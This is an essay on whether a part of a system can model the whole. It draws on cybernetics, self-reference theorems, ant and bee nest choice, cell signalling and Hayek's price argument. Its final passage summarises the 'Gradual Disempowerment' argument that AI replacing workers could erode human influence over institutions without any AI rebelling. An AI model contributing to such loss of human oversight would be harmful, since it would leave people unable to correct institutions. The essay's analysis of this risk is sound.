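Many large systems consist of pieces that we can study almost separately. Herbert Simon developed this idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and called such systems nearly decomposable. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later definition by Mie Augier and Simon, in which the components of such a system depend on one another, but interaction is much denser and faster within each component than between them.

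Simon's example was heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building, according to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run.

Suppose the building has ten rooms with ten cubicles each, thin partitions between the cubicles and thick walls between the rooms. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within minutes, while the rooms take hours to affect each other. A model of the heat flowing between every pair of cubicles would have 4,950 flows. A model that treats the levels separately would have only 495, with 45 between the cubicles in each of the ten rooms and 45 between the rooms. Someone who wants to know only how the building cools overnight can ignore the cubicles and use the 45 flows between rooms.

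Ashby describes one way a connected system can separate into pieces like this. Many variables change only when a disturbance passes some threshold, as when a citizen puts up with small damages and sues only over large ones. While a variable stays constant, it passes no disturbance on to the others. As thresholds rise, more variables stay constant, and the parts that still affect one another form smaller and smaller groups.

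If Simon is right, levels generally make a system easier to understand. *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, a set of reading notes, includes his warning that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding, because we would have to follow the interactions of all their elementary parts. This is a problem for the view that hierarchy itself makes a system hard to understand.

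Not every system divides so neatly. *Complex systems* (2011) objects that labour unions and business lobbies affect politics without being contained in the state. A lobby may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy, so it does not fit inside either. A governor can also disturb the division by acting on many parts at once. If the manager turns down every dial at six o'clock, ten rooms that were almost independent start to cool together. But the tenant can allow for this by tracking one more number, the dial setting.

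### Books and instruments

Language and writing extend a person's capacity beyond her brain. Principia Cybernetica describes language as a common extension of the brains of all members of society, and as a collective model of reality that preserves what earlier generations learned. A 500-page book with 2,000 characters a page can hold a million noughts and ones, enough to record every vote in the example above.

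The capacity argument still holds, but only because adding the book to the voter enlarges the whole as well as the part. The whole now has more states than before, and she still has no complete model of it. But she does have a complete record of the million votes, which the argument seemed to rule out.

A defender of opacity could reply that the book belongs to society and not to the voter. Turchin wrote that the models of science could not exist in individual minds outside civilization and culture, so perhaps the whole is modelling itself and she is only one of its components. This may describe science fairly, but an individual astronomer can still look up a planet's orbit and use it to answer her own question. Speed is a more serious limit. At a page a minute, the voter would need more than eight hours to read her book, and people may change their minds before she finishes.

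### The black box

Even if a governor's inner workings are hidden, someone outside can learn about them from its inputs and outputs. Ashby called this the problem of the black box, after a task in electrical engineering where an engineer has to work out what he can about the contents of a sealed box. In one real case, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective, and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair.

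The method is to record the input and the output at every step, then collect what followed what. If the experimenter knows nothing about the box, he may as well choose the inputs at random. One of Ashby's boxes has two input settings, α and β, and four possible readings, f, g, h and j. A record of seventeen steps gives this table of the next reading:

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
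|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | unknown | h | f |

Whenever a combination occurred twice, the same reading followed, so the box seems to obey a fixed rule. One entry is missing because g appeared only at the start, and nothing in the table leads back to it. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible. His most dramatic example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. Governors who learn present a milder form of the same problem, because the tenant can find out only once how the manager responds to a first complaint.

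Memory can make up for a hidden part of the box, as it did for the owner of the dog that feared cars. Suppose the heating stays on after six o'clock only when someone has booked the meeting room that morning. The tenant cannot see the bookings, but she can see who visits the booking desk. If every visit produces a booking and every booking requires a visit, she can predict the heating by remembering the morning's visits as well as someone who reads the bookings can.

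The experimenter still cannot work out the wiring from the table, just as he could not tell from the dials whether the wheel or the electrical circuit was under the cover. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's finding that any given behaviour can be produced by an indefinitely large number of relay networks. For example, a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both on may have two contacts in a row or a far more elaborate arrangement. The experimenter therefore learns the pattern shared by all networks that behave the same way, but not which of them is in the box.

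### Access and the choice of summary

These replies show that a part can know a great deal about a whole, but they assume it can get the right data. The poll works because the voter can reach anyone. Suppose that she can ask only her 1,000 nearest neighbours, who live in ten streets of 100 people, and that everyone in a street votes the same way. She then has ten independent answers instead of 1,000, and the margin of error rises from 3 points to about 31, even if the ten streets are a random selection. Ashby notes that the source of a sample can matter even in chemistry, where Rayleigh and Ramsay found that some specimens of nitrogen consistently gave different atomic weights from others.

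The black box method needs still more access, because the experimenter must be able to change the inputs. The tenant can open a window or complain, but she cannot raise the price of fuel to see how the manager responds. Unlike an astronomer, whose calculations do not affect the planets, she may also change the manager's behaviour by asking questions.

A summary also helps only if the observer knows which one matters. Ashby describes a machine with four states, in which a leads to b, b stays at b, and c and d lead to each other. Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, including keeping them all separate and merging them all, and ten states can be grouped in 115,975. Only six of the fifteen groupings leave the machine predictable. Merging a with b and c with d shows whether the machine will come to rest or alternate forever. Keeping a separate and merging the other three shows whether it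 has left its starting state. Neither grouping provides the information that the other does. Merging all four states gives a model that is never wrong, but it implies only that the machine still exists.

For the same reason, an accurate poll could miss what a governed unit wants to know. Suppose one of the million people tells many of the others how to vote. A random sample of 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance of including her, and if it does, it counts her vote like any other. A voter who reads the poll might learn that support fell from 60% to 40% in a week without suspecting that one person caused the change.

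Similarly, a user could check each reason on the global brain's shortened list, but could not tell from the list alone whether it left out something important.

Physicists often know which question to ask. Ashby points out that an astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars wants to know whether it will contract into a ball or spread into a disc, rather than the path of every star. A governed system may have no such guidance, because the question that matters may depend on a purpose the system has no information about.

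These difficulties are serious, but they do not restore the original claim that a lower level cannot model a higher one. A voter with a telephone has better access than one without, though both are parts of the same whole. An observer can also discover that a summary is bad when its predictions fail, and try another. The search may be long, and *The Structure of Opacity* argues that no general procedure can determine in advance whether a shortcut exists. But as the essay acknowledges, the theorems behind this argument are about the worst case, and a particular governor may be quite simple.

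### The principle of incomplete knowledge

*The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge* (Heylighen, 1993), a general principle from Principia Cybernetica, states that the model in a control system is "necessarily incomplete". Heylighen gives six reasons, which vary in strength.

Two limits on a controller's information come from physics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how much information any controller can get, and because nothing travels faster than light, information is always slightly out of date when it arrives. Both limits are real but hardly matter in an office. For example, the delay for a light signal over thirty metres is about a ten-millionth of a second.

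Another ground is Simon's principle of bounded rationality, that real decision-makers never have all the information they need to make the best decision. This seems true of managers, but it nearly restates the conclusion. Heylighen also cites a generalization of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that a system cannot represent itself completely. That claim needs separate treatment.

Heylighen's more general argument is that a model must be simpler than what it represents. Otherwise trial and error would take as long in the model as in the world, and the controller could never anticipate anything. But a model can be faster without being simpler. Ashby mentions two pendulums, one beating every second and the other every half-second, whose motions match exactly when measured on different timescales. The fast one completes ten beats before the slow one does, so it could be used to predict the slow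 one's position at each beat. Heylighen could fairly answer that nobody can build a faster copy of an economy. When the environment is far larger than the controller, some simplification is unavoidable.

Finally, he argues that controllers build their models by blind variation, which we cannot expect to produce a complete picture of an infinitely complex environment. This argument depends largely on the environment being infinitely complex, since random inputs were enough to fill in seven of the eight entries for Ashby's sealed box. Still, the principle is probably true for a controller in a rich environment, if only because there is so much that its model could leave out.

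This argument cannot explain why only the lower level should fail to understand the other. Heylighen applies it to any control system, including the highest controller. The manager's model of the tenant is as certain to be incomplete as her model of him. If he does not know that the window beside her desk has been stuck open since March, he may keep turning up the heat on her floor without understanding why it stays cold. If he still knows more about her than she knows about him, the cause must be some difference between them, such as his access to the fuel bills and the heating records for every floor, when she can read only the dial.

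## Modelling a whole from inside it

Heylighen argues that every controller's model is incomplete, partly because a system cannot represent itself completely and so cannot fully know how its own actions will come back to it as disturbances. A part that tries to model its whole has the same difficulty. If the tenant makes a complete model of the building, the model must include the tenant, her model and whatever she does because of it. Writing the model in a notebook doesn't solve this, because the notebook is in the building too.

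Some versions of this argument are theorems about physical systems or formal languages, while others extend these theorems to firms and societies, where they may hold only by analogy.

### The observer's own state

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains him or her. A later paper, *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse*, sets out the main steps, which come to this:

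1. An observer can learn something by measuring only if it makes a difference to the observer's own state. A measurement therefore assigns a state of the observer to each state of the measured system.
2. If the observer is part of the measured system, the observer's state is one component of the system's state.
3. If two states of the whole have the same observer component, the observer cannot tell them apart.
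4. Unless the case is trivial, at least two such states exist, because something outside the observer can vary while the observer stays the same.

Suppose the tenant's only record is a notebook page that is either marked or blank, and the rest of the building is a single lamp in the cellar. The whole has four states, and a mark fits two of them, one with the lamp on and one with it off. If she checks the lamp at noon and marks the page only if it is on, the notebook correctly records whether the lamp was on at noon. But if the lamp may have changed since, the mark no longer shows which state the building is in now. Breuer's theorem therefore concerns present states.

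Breuer's result resembles the earlier argument from counting states, but it covers more cases. Counting does not work for continuous quantities, because a line has as many points as a square. Breuer's argument still works there, because it needs only two states that differ outside the observer and agree inside. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the reason in the classical case: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. Breuer proves the theorem for both deterministic and random systems, so it does not depend on quantum uncertainty.

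Physicists disagree about how much such theorems prove. In relational quantum mechanics, which describes every system relative to another system, a system cannot measure itself. Carlo Rovelli claimed that this follows from certain impossibility theorems. Others have questioned whether the theorems apply to self-measurement, so *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) adopts the impossibility of self-measurement as an axiom.

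Breuer's theorem implies that neither the tenant nor the manager can distinguish every state of the office building, which contains them both. It implies nothing about the tenant's model of the manager, because he does not contain her.

### Devices that predict each other

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, asks what a device that predicts, observes or remembers can guarantee about the universe it belongs to. He reduces the device to a set-up, which covers all its inputs, including the question, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some set-up guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

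Every device fails on some question. Suppose a computer makes a prediction at nine o'clock about the deterministic universe it is part of. All the possible nine o'clock states in which its display shows "yes" evolve under the laws of physics into a set of noon states. The computer must predict whether the universe's state at noon will lie outside that set. If the display shows "yes", the noon state will be inside the set, and if it shows "no", the noon state will be outside, so either answer is wrong. More time or computing power would not help, and neither would putting the correct answer into the program. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, the French mathematician Laplace was wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

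This is a theorem, but the question is constructed specifically for the device that cannot answer it. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity, some possible device can infer it, so a second computer might answer the question that the first cannot. Someone who wants to know tomorrow's temperature may never need to ask such a question.

Wolpert's result about pairs of devices is more relevant to levels of control. Suppose the manager and the tenant each have a computer. He sets his to answer "Will hers show yes?" and she sets hers to answer "Will his show no?" If hers shows "yes", his must show "yes" to be right, which makes hers wrong. If hers shows "no", his must show "no" to be right, and hers is wrong again. So at least one computer must give a wrong answer. Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other, where "distinguishable" means that the set-up of one never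 restricts the set-up of the other.

The theorem does not imply that the tenant's computer is the one that fails. It does not even imply that devices can be ranked by which infers which, because with three devices, any two of which are distinguishable, A may infer B while B infers C and C infers A.

Nor does failure have to be complete. In a version with probabilities, Wolpert gives a device an accuracy of 1 if it is always right about the other's conclusion and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss. If each device has two equally likely set-ups, chosen independently of the other's, then

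accuracy of A × accuracy of B ≤ 1/4

Both can reach 1/2. If one were perfect, the other could reach at most 1/4, which means about five right answers in eight.

Wolpert comes closest to arguing for opacity when he uses a stronger relation. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any set-up and still guarantee a correct answer about what the other will conclude. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) repeats his result that no two devices can strongly infer each other. At most one device in a universe can therefore strongly infer all the others, which Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem".

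It also follows from his definitions that if the manager strongly infers the tenant, she cannot infer him even in the weaker sense. Whatever set-up she would use to find out whether he will answer yes, he can force her into it, work out her conclusion and give the opposite answer. This limit on what a lower level can predict about a higher one holds only if the manager can both set her up as he likes and predict her without error. Giving orders is not enough, since a timer that turns the dial sets the thermostat's goal but predicts nothing. The tenant also loses only the guarantee of being right. If the manager rarely chooses to give the opposite answer, she may still be right about him on most days.

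Wolpert's last limit concerns devices that keep track of their own question. Suppose the manager may be considering any of 100 yes-or-no questions. There are 200 combinations of question and answer, so the tenant needs 200 questions to ask about each one. She then has 400 combinations of her own, and the manager has only 100 questions to ask about them. At least one of them therefore cannot even ask about all of the other's combinations. The argument is correct, but it requires a separate question for each combination. If the tenant could ask whether the manager's combination was in the first half of a list, and keep halving, she could identify it with eight questions.

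### Languages and metalanguages

Logicians found a similar limit in languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", as the most famous example of a sentence that refers to itself. The liar sentence is true if and only if it is not true.

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski turned this puzzle into a theorem. Suppose a formal language includes arithmetic and can define truth for all its own sentences. We can number its sentences, so statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. The language would then have a sentence that amounts to "Sentence N is not true", where N is that sentence's own number, and the contradiction would return. So no such language can define truth for all its own sentences. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) quotes Kurt Gödel's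 view that this is the true reason formal systems containing arithmetic have undecidable propositions, which they can neither prove nor disprove.

A richer language, or metalanguage, can define truth for the original one. But as *From Complementarity to Bootstrapping of Distinctions* notes, the metalanguage has its own interpretation, so the same question arises one level up.

Tarski's theorem also implies that a language cannot define truth for a metalanguage that contains it, because that definition would cover the language's own sentences too. If the language has arithmetic, it can still describe the metalanguage's grammar and rules of proof by numbering sentences and doing arithmetic on the numbers. It can also define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, but not for all of them at once.

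Turchin (1991), in *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands*, treats a metalanguage as controlling the language it describes. In his definition, a controller receives statements from the controlled system and sends it commands. A logician using a metalanguage examines the sentences and theories of the lower language, then changes that language by constructing more of them. If we accept this, Tarski's theorem looks like a proof that some controlled systems cannot fully describe what controls them.

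Turchin's comparison describes fairly well how people improve a language, but Tarski's theorem would hold even if the logician wrote down a definition of truth and never used it to change a sentence. People who use the lower language can also learn the higher one. A tenant who has only ever talked about temperature can learn to talk about fuel contracts, even though she is under the manager. The comparison is therefore only an analogy when applied to governed people.

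Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, similarly argued that some questions about an organization are undecidable in the language of its operations, so a metasystem with a richer language has to decide them. For example, two workshops may both need the only crane on Monday. If they can talk only about their own schedules, they cannot settle who gets it. A manager who can also talk about the value of each order to the firm may settle it easily.

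This is good advice about the crane, but it is not an application of Gödel's theorem. A proposition is undecidable in a formal system with fixed axioms, and workshops have no fixed axioms. If someone told them what each order was worth, they could decide for themselves. The richer language does not make the manager all-knowing either. Pickering (2004), in *The science of the unknowable*, reads all of Beer's projects as expressing the view that no amount of knowledge will let us master the world or end its surprises.

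### What a description leaves out

Heylighen cites *On the partiality of self-reference* (1990), a chapter by the Swedish systems theorist Lars Löfgren, which argues that every consistent form of self-reference must be partial. *Complementarity in Language* (Löfgren, 1992) explains the idea more fully, using the example of a computer program that prints its own description. Such programs exist, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, so self-reference is possible. But the printed description does not include how a machine turns that description into behaviour.

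Löfgren divides the missing part into steps. A number encodes the program and decodes into a list of instructions, the list specifies a machine, and the machine runs. A program can print the list of instructions as well as the number. If it controls a device that builds machines, as von Neumann suggested, it can even produce a copy of its own machine. The last step, from the machine to its behaviour, always relies on something the description leaves out. Genes likewise depend on surroundings they do not describe.

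Löfgren's general principle covers every language, from genetic code to English, but the argument for it is looser than the mathematics behind Kleene's theorem. He reasons that descriptions are finite and fixed, while the things they describe may be infinite and changing. This does not by itself show that a description must leave something out, since "all the even numbers" is a finite description of an infinite set and omits none of them.

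Löfgren does give a proof in one case, in *Phenomena of autonomy with explanations in introspective language* (1998). The paper considers a language for describing sets, in which any condition can pick out some of the members of a set already described. Let U be the set of all sets that the language can describe, and suppose the language can describe U. It can then also describe z, the set of those members of U that are not members of themselves. Since the language can describe z, z belongs to U, so z is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The language therefore cannot describe U, although someone outside the language can see that U is a set. As with Tarski's theorem, the language cannot describe a fact about itself as a whole, and Löfgren accepts that a metalanguage, where one exists, can supply the description.

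### Predictions that undo themselves

A prediction can also fail because the person it is about hears it. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made this point about predicting people's choices. Suppose a colleague knows the tenant's habits and predicts that she will open the window at ten. The prediction may well come true if he seals it in an envelope, but if he tells her, she may leave the window shut to annoy him. If she always does the opposite of what he tells her to expect, no prediction he tells her can be right. This holds even if her brain is completely deterministic, because hearing the prediction changes its state.

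Many predictions survive being told. Suppose the canteen announces that x% of the staff will come to lunch, and people avoid crowds, so that the share who actually come is

90 − x/2

An announcement of 80% brings in only 50%, but an announcement of 60% brings in exactly 60%. If the response has no sudden jumps, at least one announcement will always come true. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of its subject learning it, and points out that adaptive control in engineering already does this. The tenant who opens or shuts a window is harder to predict because her response jumps to the opposite of whatever is announced.

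MacKay's logical point applies to the higher level as well as the lower. The tenant can falsify a prediction that the manager tells her, and the manager can do the same to one she tells him. Either can avoid this by keeping the prediction private.

### Inside and outside

These limits apply to the whole as well as to its parts. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* proves, within its own definitions, that no observer can observe its own state perfectly, so an organism's or a society's model of itself would also be imperfect. Counting properties gives a similar result. A system with ten states has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 yes-or-no properties, one for each set of states, so it has too few states to represent each property with a different one. According to a passage quoted in *Physical unknowables*, even the universe cannot contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe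 does.

The limits also allow a great deal of knowledge. Breuer's theorem guarantees only that the tenant will confuse at least one pair of states of the building. Those two states might differ only in the position of a paper clip in a drawer she has never opened. She might know the temperature of every room, the terms of the fuel contract and the manager's reasons for every setting, and the theorem would still be true.

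Breuer's limit does not apply to an outside observer of a separate system, such as an astronomer whose notes are not part of the planet she studies. Wolpert's theorem on pairs of devices covers separate systems, but only when each device is used to infer the other. An outside observer's situation changes if the observer and the system affect each other. *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* treats an observer as part of a larger system when the interaction changes the observer too much to ignore.

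A tenant who reads last year's dial settings in a logbook is outside in this sense, because she cannot alter them. If she wants to predict tomorrow's setting, and the manager adjusts the dial whenever he sees her taking notes, she has to predict her own behaviour as well as his. This matters more the more strongly he reacts. If her note-taking affects the setting on one day in a hundred, a model that leaves her out will be wrong for that reason at most that often.

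## What ants, cells and buyers know of the whole

A part could know nearly everything about the whole, or nearly nothing, within the limits on modelling a whole from inside. Studying a whole that an outsider can watch together with its members helps show how much the parts know. Biologists can do this with social insects, since an ant colony of a few hundred workers fits in a laboratory and they can label every bee in a swarm.

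### Ants choosing a nest

The ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* is about two and a half millimetres long and lives in cracks between rocks. When something damages the nest, scouts look for another. A scout that finds a good cavity goes home and leads a second ant to it, and the second ant inspects the cavity for herself. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, they carry the rest of the colony there, without any ant being in charge of the move.

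*Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2012) compared how ant colonies and lone ants choose a nest. Each colony or lone ant was offered either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight nests, four of each kind. Lone ants chose well between two nests. With eight, according to Science News, they chose a good nest only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Colonies chose well about 90% of the time in both cases, as Inside Science's *When Ants Get Together to Make a Decision* (2012) reports. An ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight nests, while a lone ant had to visit many more. Sasaki and Pratt observed the visits and choices, and they proposed "cognitive overload" as the explanation for the lone ants' failure.

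A colony can favour the better nest even if no ant has seen both. Suppose 50 scouts find a good nest and 50 find a poor one, and each ant has an 80% chance of accepting the good nest and a 20% chance of accepting the poor one. On average, 40 ants settle on the good nest and 10 on the poor one. If each of them then brings one more ant to her nest, and the newcomers accept or reject it at the same rates, the totals become 72 and 12. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (2011) argues that real colonies could work in much the same way, with each ant simply accepting or rejecting the site in front of her. Biologists at the University of Bristol fitted a related species with tiny radio tags and gave colonies a poor nest nearby and a good one nine times further away. The colonies chose the distant nest, although very few ants had compared the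 two.

These ants can compare nests, however. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, measured how long a move took with one nest available and with two. Lone ants took longer with two, as expected if they went back and forth comparing them. Colonies took less time with two, as in a race that ends when the first runner finishes. If a colony would take anywhere from 100 to 200 minutes to choose each nest on its own, the average is 150 minutes, but the faster of two such nests takes only about 133. Both differences only just reached the usual level of statistical significance, and neither pattern fitted the data perfectly. An ant with no memory of the nests she had visited should also have settled sooner with two available, so the lone ants' slowness suggests that they remembered.

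An ant in a colony knows little about the alternatives partly because she doesn't need to. She could compare two nests herself, but other ants have already looked at the second one. With eight nests, her own capacity becomes the limit, and the colony takes account of more than she could. We should be careful when comparing a lone ant with a colony, since a worker almost never has to choose a home alone and evolution has not prepared her for it. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* also warns against assuming that members of a swarm are simple. Modellers have represented ants as tiny magnets and fish as on-off light sensors, although both have considerable abilities as individuals.

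The colony is not better at everything, either. In Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues' *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (2013), colonies and lone ants chose between a dark nest, which these ants prefer, and a nest whose brightness the experimenters could adjust. Colonies did better when the two nests were almost equally dark, but lone ants did better when the difference was obvious. The colony contains the ant in both cases, so containment does not determine which is more capable.

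### Bees choosing a tree

In late spring, a crowded honey bee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and they hang in a cluster from a branch while scouts search for a hollow tree. A returning scout performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster, and the angle and length of its central run indicate the direction and distance of the site.

For *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees* (1999), Seeley and Buhrman labelled every bee in three swarms and filmed every dance. Each swarm danced for 12 to 16 hours, but working out which bees had danced for which sites took more than 250 hours per swarm.

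| Swarm | Bees | Bees that danced | Sites advertised | Place of the chosen site in order of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,252 | 73 | 13 | 9th |
| 2 | 2,357 | 47 | 5 | 2nd |
| 3 | 3,649 | 149 | 11 | 7th |

Most bees in a swarm visit no site before the decision, and very few scouts visit more than one, yet the dancers end up advertising a single site. Seeley and Buhrman found that this happens mainly because bees dancing for the other sites stop, and less often because bees switch sites. A scout returning from an excellent site may dance a hundred circuits or more, so excellent sites gain support faster and lose it more slowly.

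Seeley and Buhrman describe the swarm as using a "weighted additive strategy", which means scoring every option on every relevant feature and choosing the one with the highest total. This is an interpretation of what the swarm achieves, since no bee adds up the scores and the films record only dances.

A honeybee swarm chooses its nest site well. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (*American Scientist*, 2006) took swarms to a nearly treeless island off Maine and offered each one four 15-litre nest boxes and one 40-litre box, which suits a colony better. Nearly every swarm chose the large box, although scouts never found it first.

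Seeley and colleagues also tested what the scouts need to know before the swarm can leave. The results suggest that scouts respond to how many other scouts are at their site, rather than keeping track of all the dances and waiting for agreement. Swarms with two equally good boxes regularly took off while bees were still dancing strongly for both. Preparations for flight began once about 15 bees were at a box together, when roughly 150 were visiting it in all. Seeley and colleagues then put five identical boxes side by side, so that the same number of scouts spread out among them. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 minutes with a single box.

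A scout therefore seems to act on one fact about the whole: whether her own site has enough visitors. How she senses this was still unknown in 2006. Her model of the whole is very partial, like the voter's estimate from a poll, but it contains what she needs to choose her next action.

The other bees know less. Beekman and colleagues, in *Animal Behaviour*, estimate that about 5% of a swarm has visited the new home before take-off. The rest have paid no attention to the dances. When the scouts reach a quorum, they run through the cluster, pressing against other bees and vibrating, and those bees warm their flight muscles to between 33 and 35 degrees. Like the office thermostat, they receive a target temperature without the reasons for it. But scouts had been dancing on the surface of the cluster for up to three days, so any bee that followed a dance could have learned at least the location.

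### Cells and their neighbours

A cell in a body cannot go and inspect the alternatives, so any information it receives about the body comes through its surroundings. Some of this information is electrical. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and small channels called gap junctions connect many cells to their neighbours and let current flow between them. The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues change these voltages to see how tissue responds.

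In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin reported experiments on tadpoles given cancer-causing genes. Cells that would form tumour-like growths had an abnormal voltage before the growths were visible. When the researchers added ion channels that made the voltage more negative, fewer growths formed, although the cancer genes were still present.

Levin interprets such results to mean that cells sharing electrical signals pursue the large goals of the tissue, such as building an organ of the right shape. On his account, a cell that loses the connection pursues only its own small goals, to survive and divide, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. These goals, and the idea that a cell's "self" shrinks to its own boundary, are an interpretation of the measured voltages and number of growths. A sceptical biologist could say that voltage changes which molecules enter a cell, and so how fast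 it divides, without the cell representing any goal.

On either reading, the cell's normal behaviour depends on signals from the collective, and it can respond to them without a model of the body. If cancer begins when a cell loses these signals, the cell loses access to a restraint but loses no understanding of the animal, since it never had any.

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, tries to turn the relation between layers into mathematics. The version of January 2026 treats cells, organs and organisms as a stack, in which what each layer does determines what the next one has to work with. A layer's policy is a set of constraints on its behaviour. Its weakness, w, is the number of different ways in which the layer could still complete its behaviour within those constraints. His theorem, the Law of the Stack, is

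u + n ≤ 2ʷ

Here n is the number of outputs that count as correct for the layer above. The utility u, Bennett's measure of adaptability, is the largest number of further options that a correct policy in that layer can leave open.

The proof counts the statements the higher layer can make. Each way of completing the lower layer's behaviour supplies at most one term in which the higher layer can describe and constrain what it does. A statement either includes a given term or leaves it out, so w terms allow at most 2ʷ statements, and a policy in the higher layer can't leave open more than that. The limit is 8 if the lower layer has three completions and 32 if it has five.

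Bennett concludes that making a higher layer more adaptable requires loosening the layer below. This follows only if the higher layer has reached its limit. A layer that has reached 10 out of a possible 32 could improve a great deal without any change below it. The theorem is also about how many options a layer has, not what it knows. A lower layer could have many options and no model of the layer above, like a gas molecule, or few options and a good model, like a prisoner who knows the prison's routine.

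Bennett calls the paper's account of cancer an analogy. Suppose three parts must all follow the same policy. The first can rest or grow, the second can rest or move, and the third can only rest, so they can cooperate by resting. If an order from above forbids the first part to rest, no policy suits all three. The first keeps growing while the other two rest together, and Bennett compares the first part to a tumour. In this model, the collective breaks up because control from above is too tight. In Levin's account, the cell breaks away because it has lost its connection to the collective, which sounds more like too little control. Bennett could reply that a part under impossible constraints escapes by cutting itself off, but the theorem doesn't show that this happens in tissue, and the paper leaves experimental tests to future work.

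### The price of tin

Bennett also gives the example of a planned economy, in which the planner's orders prevent people from adapting to local conditions that the planner knows nothing about. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He thought that most of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which ships are half-empty or which machines are idle, and that no central office could collect it in time to use it.

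Hayek's best-known example is tin. If someone discovers a new use for the metal, or one of its sources disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer who has never heard of the new use or the lost source starts using less tin. Makers of substitutes for tin likewise use less of their own materials when those become more expensive. Hayek thought it very significant that the users of tin did not need to know which of the two causes had made it scarcer.

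Like the set-point on the office dial, a price changes what people do without including the reasons behind it. But the buyer can also read that a mine has flooded, telephone a supplier or ask a competitor.

A buyer sometimes needs to know why tin has become scarce. A manufacturer deciding whether to spend a year converting his factory to aluminium needs to know whether a tin mine will be closed for a month or for good, and today's price may be the same in both cases. Hayek could answer that there are also prices for tin delivered next year, which will be high only if traders expect the shortage to last. But those prices exist because some traders find out about the mine. The market therefore needs some people to know the reasons for a shortage, though most can remain ignorant of them.

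The manager knew why he chose 18 degrees, but nobody chose the price of tin, so nobody is withholding an explanation from the buyer. To understand the price, someone would have to reconstruct the decisions of thousands of buyers and sellers, most of whom know only their own part. Economists can still explain in general terms why the price rose, just as Seeley could explain a swarm's decision.

### The global brain

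In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) treats society as an organism and the market as a control system within it that has no central controller. Factories and refineries correspond to digestion, roads to arteries, and the police and army to an immune system. The global brain serves as the nervous system, and Heylighen expects it to interpret information and start actions by itself. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, its capabilities will far surpass those of individual people. Heylighen has described its intelligence as one that we "as yet cannot imagine".

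This claim is weaker than a claim of opacity, because the words "as yet" leave open that people will be able to imagine the intelligence later. Failing to imagine an intelligence in advance is also different from failing to understand what it does once it exists. Few people in 1900 could have imagined a search engine, but children now use them and have a fair idea of what to expect. Heylighen's predictions for the superorganism, which include automated distribution of goods and a worldwide consensus about values, are also quite easy to picture.

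He is also cautious about comparing society to an organism. He asks whether it is useful to view society as if it were an individual, and leaves aside whether it strictly is one. He and Campbell see human society as only weakly integrated, and he writes that humans, unlike social insects, are "genetically ambivalent" towards social systems. He compares society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live separately as well as together.

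Weak integration affects what a member can know. A worker bee has no life outside the colony, but a person belongs to a family, a firm and a country at once, and can use what she learns in one to judge another. She can also leave a firm and write a book about it. On Turchin's account, contact with other cultures similarly helped people examine their norms. But a weakly integrated society may have no single mind or purpose for its members to understand, and someone who looks for one may mistake the sum of separate decisions for intention.

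Heylighen expects society to become more closely integrated and argues that this will increase individual freedom and diversity. Critics of the organism metaphor fear the opposite, since a cell in a body has very little freedom. The evidence from ants and cells suggests that tighter integration often leaves each member with a narrower view, but it doesn't settle whether people would become more or less free.

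### Losing influence over institutions

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Firms needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only through people who found some use for them. If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will be under less pressure to serve people. This can happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, and the loss of influence may be hard to reverse by the time people agree that it has happened.

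Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers. A customer who thinks a refusal was unfair can ask one of them to reconsider, and the officers may object together if a new rule is cruel. If the bank replaces them with an AI system that makes fewer errors, its customers may get better decisions on average. But fewer people inside the bank now know how it treats its customers, and no one can slow the bank down by refusing to cooperate.

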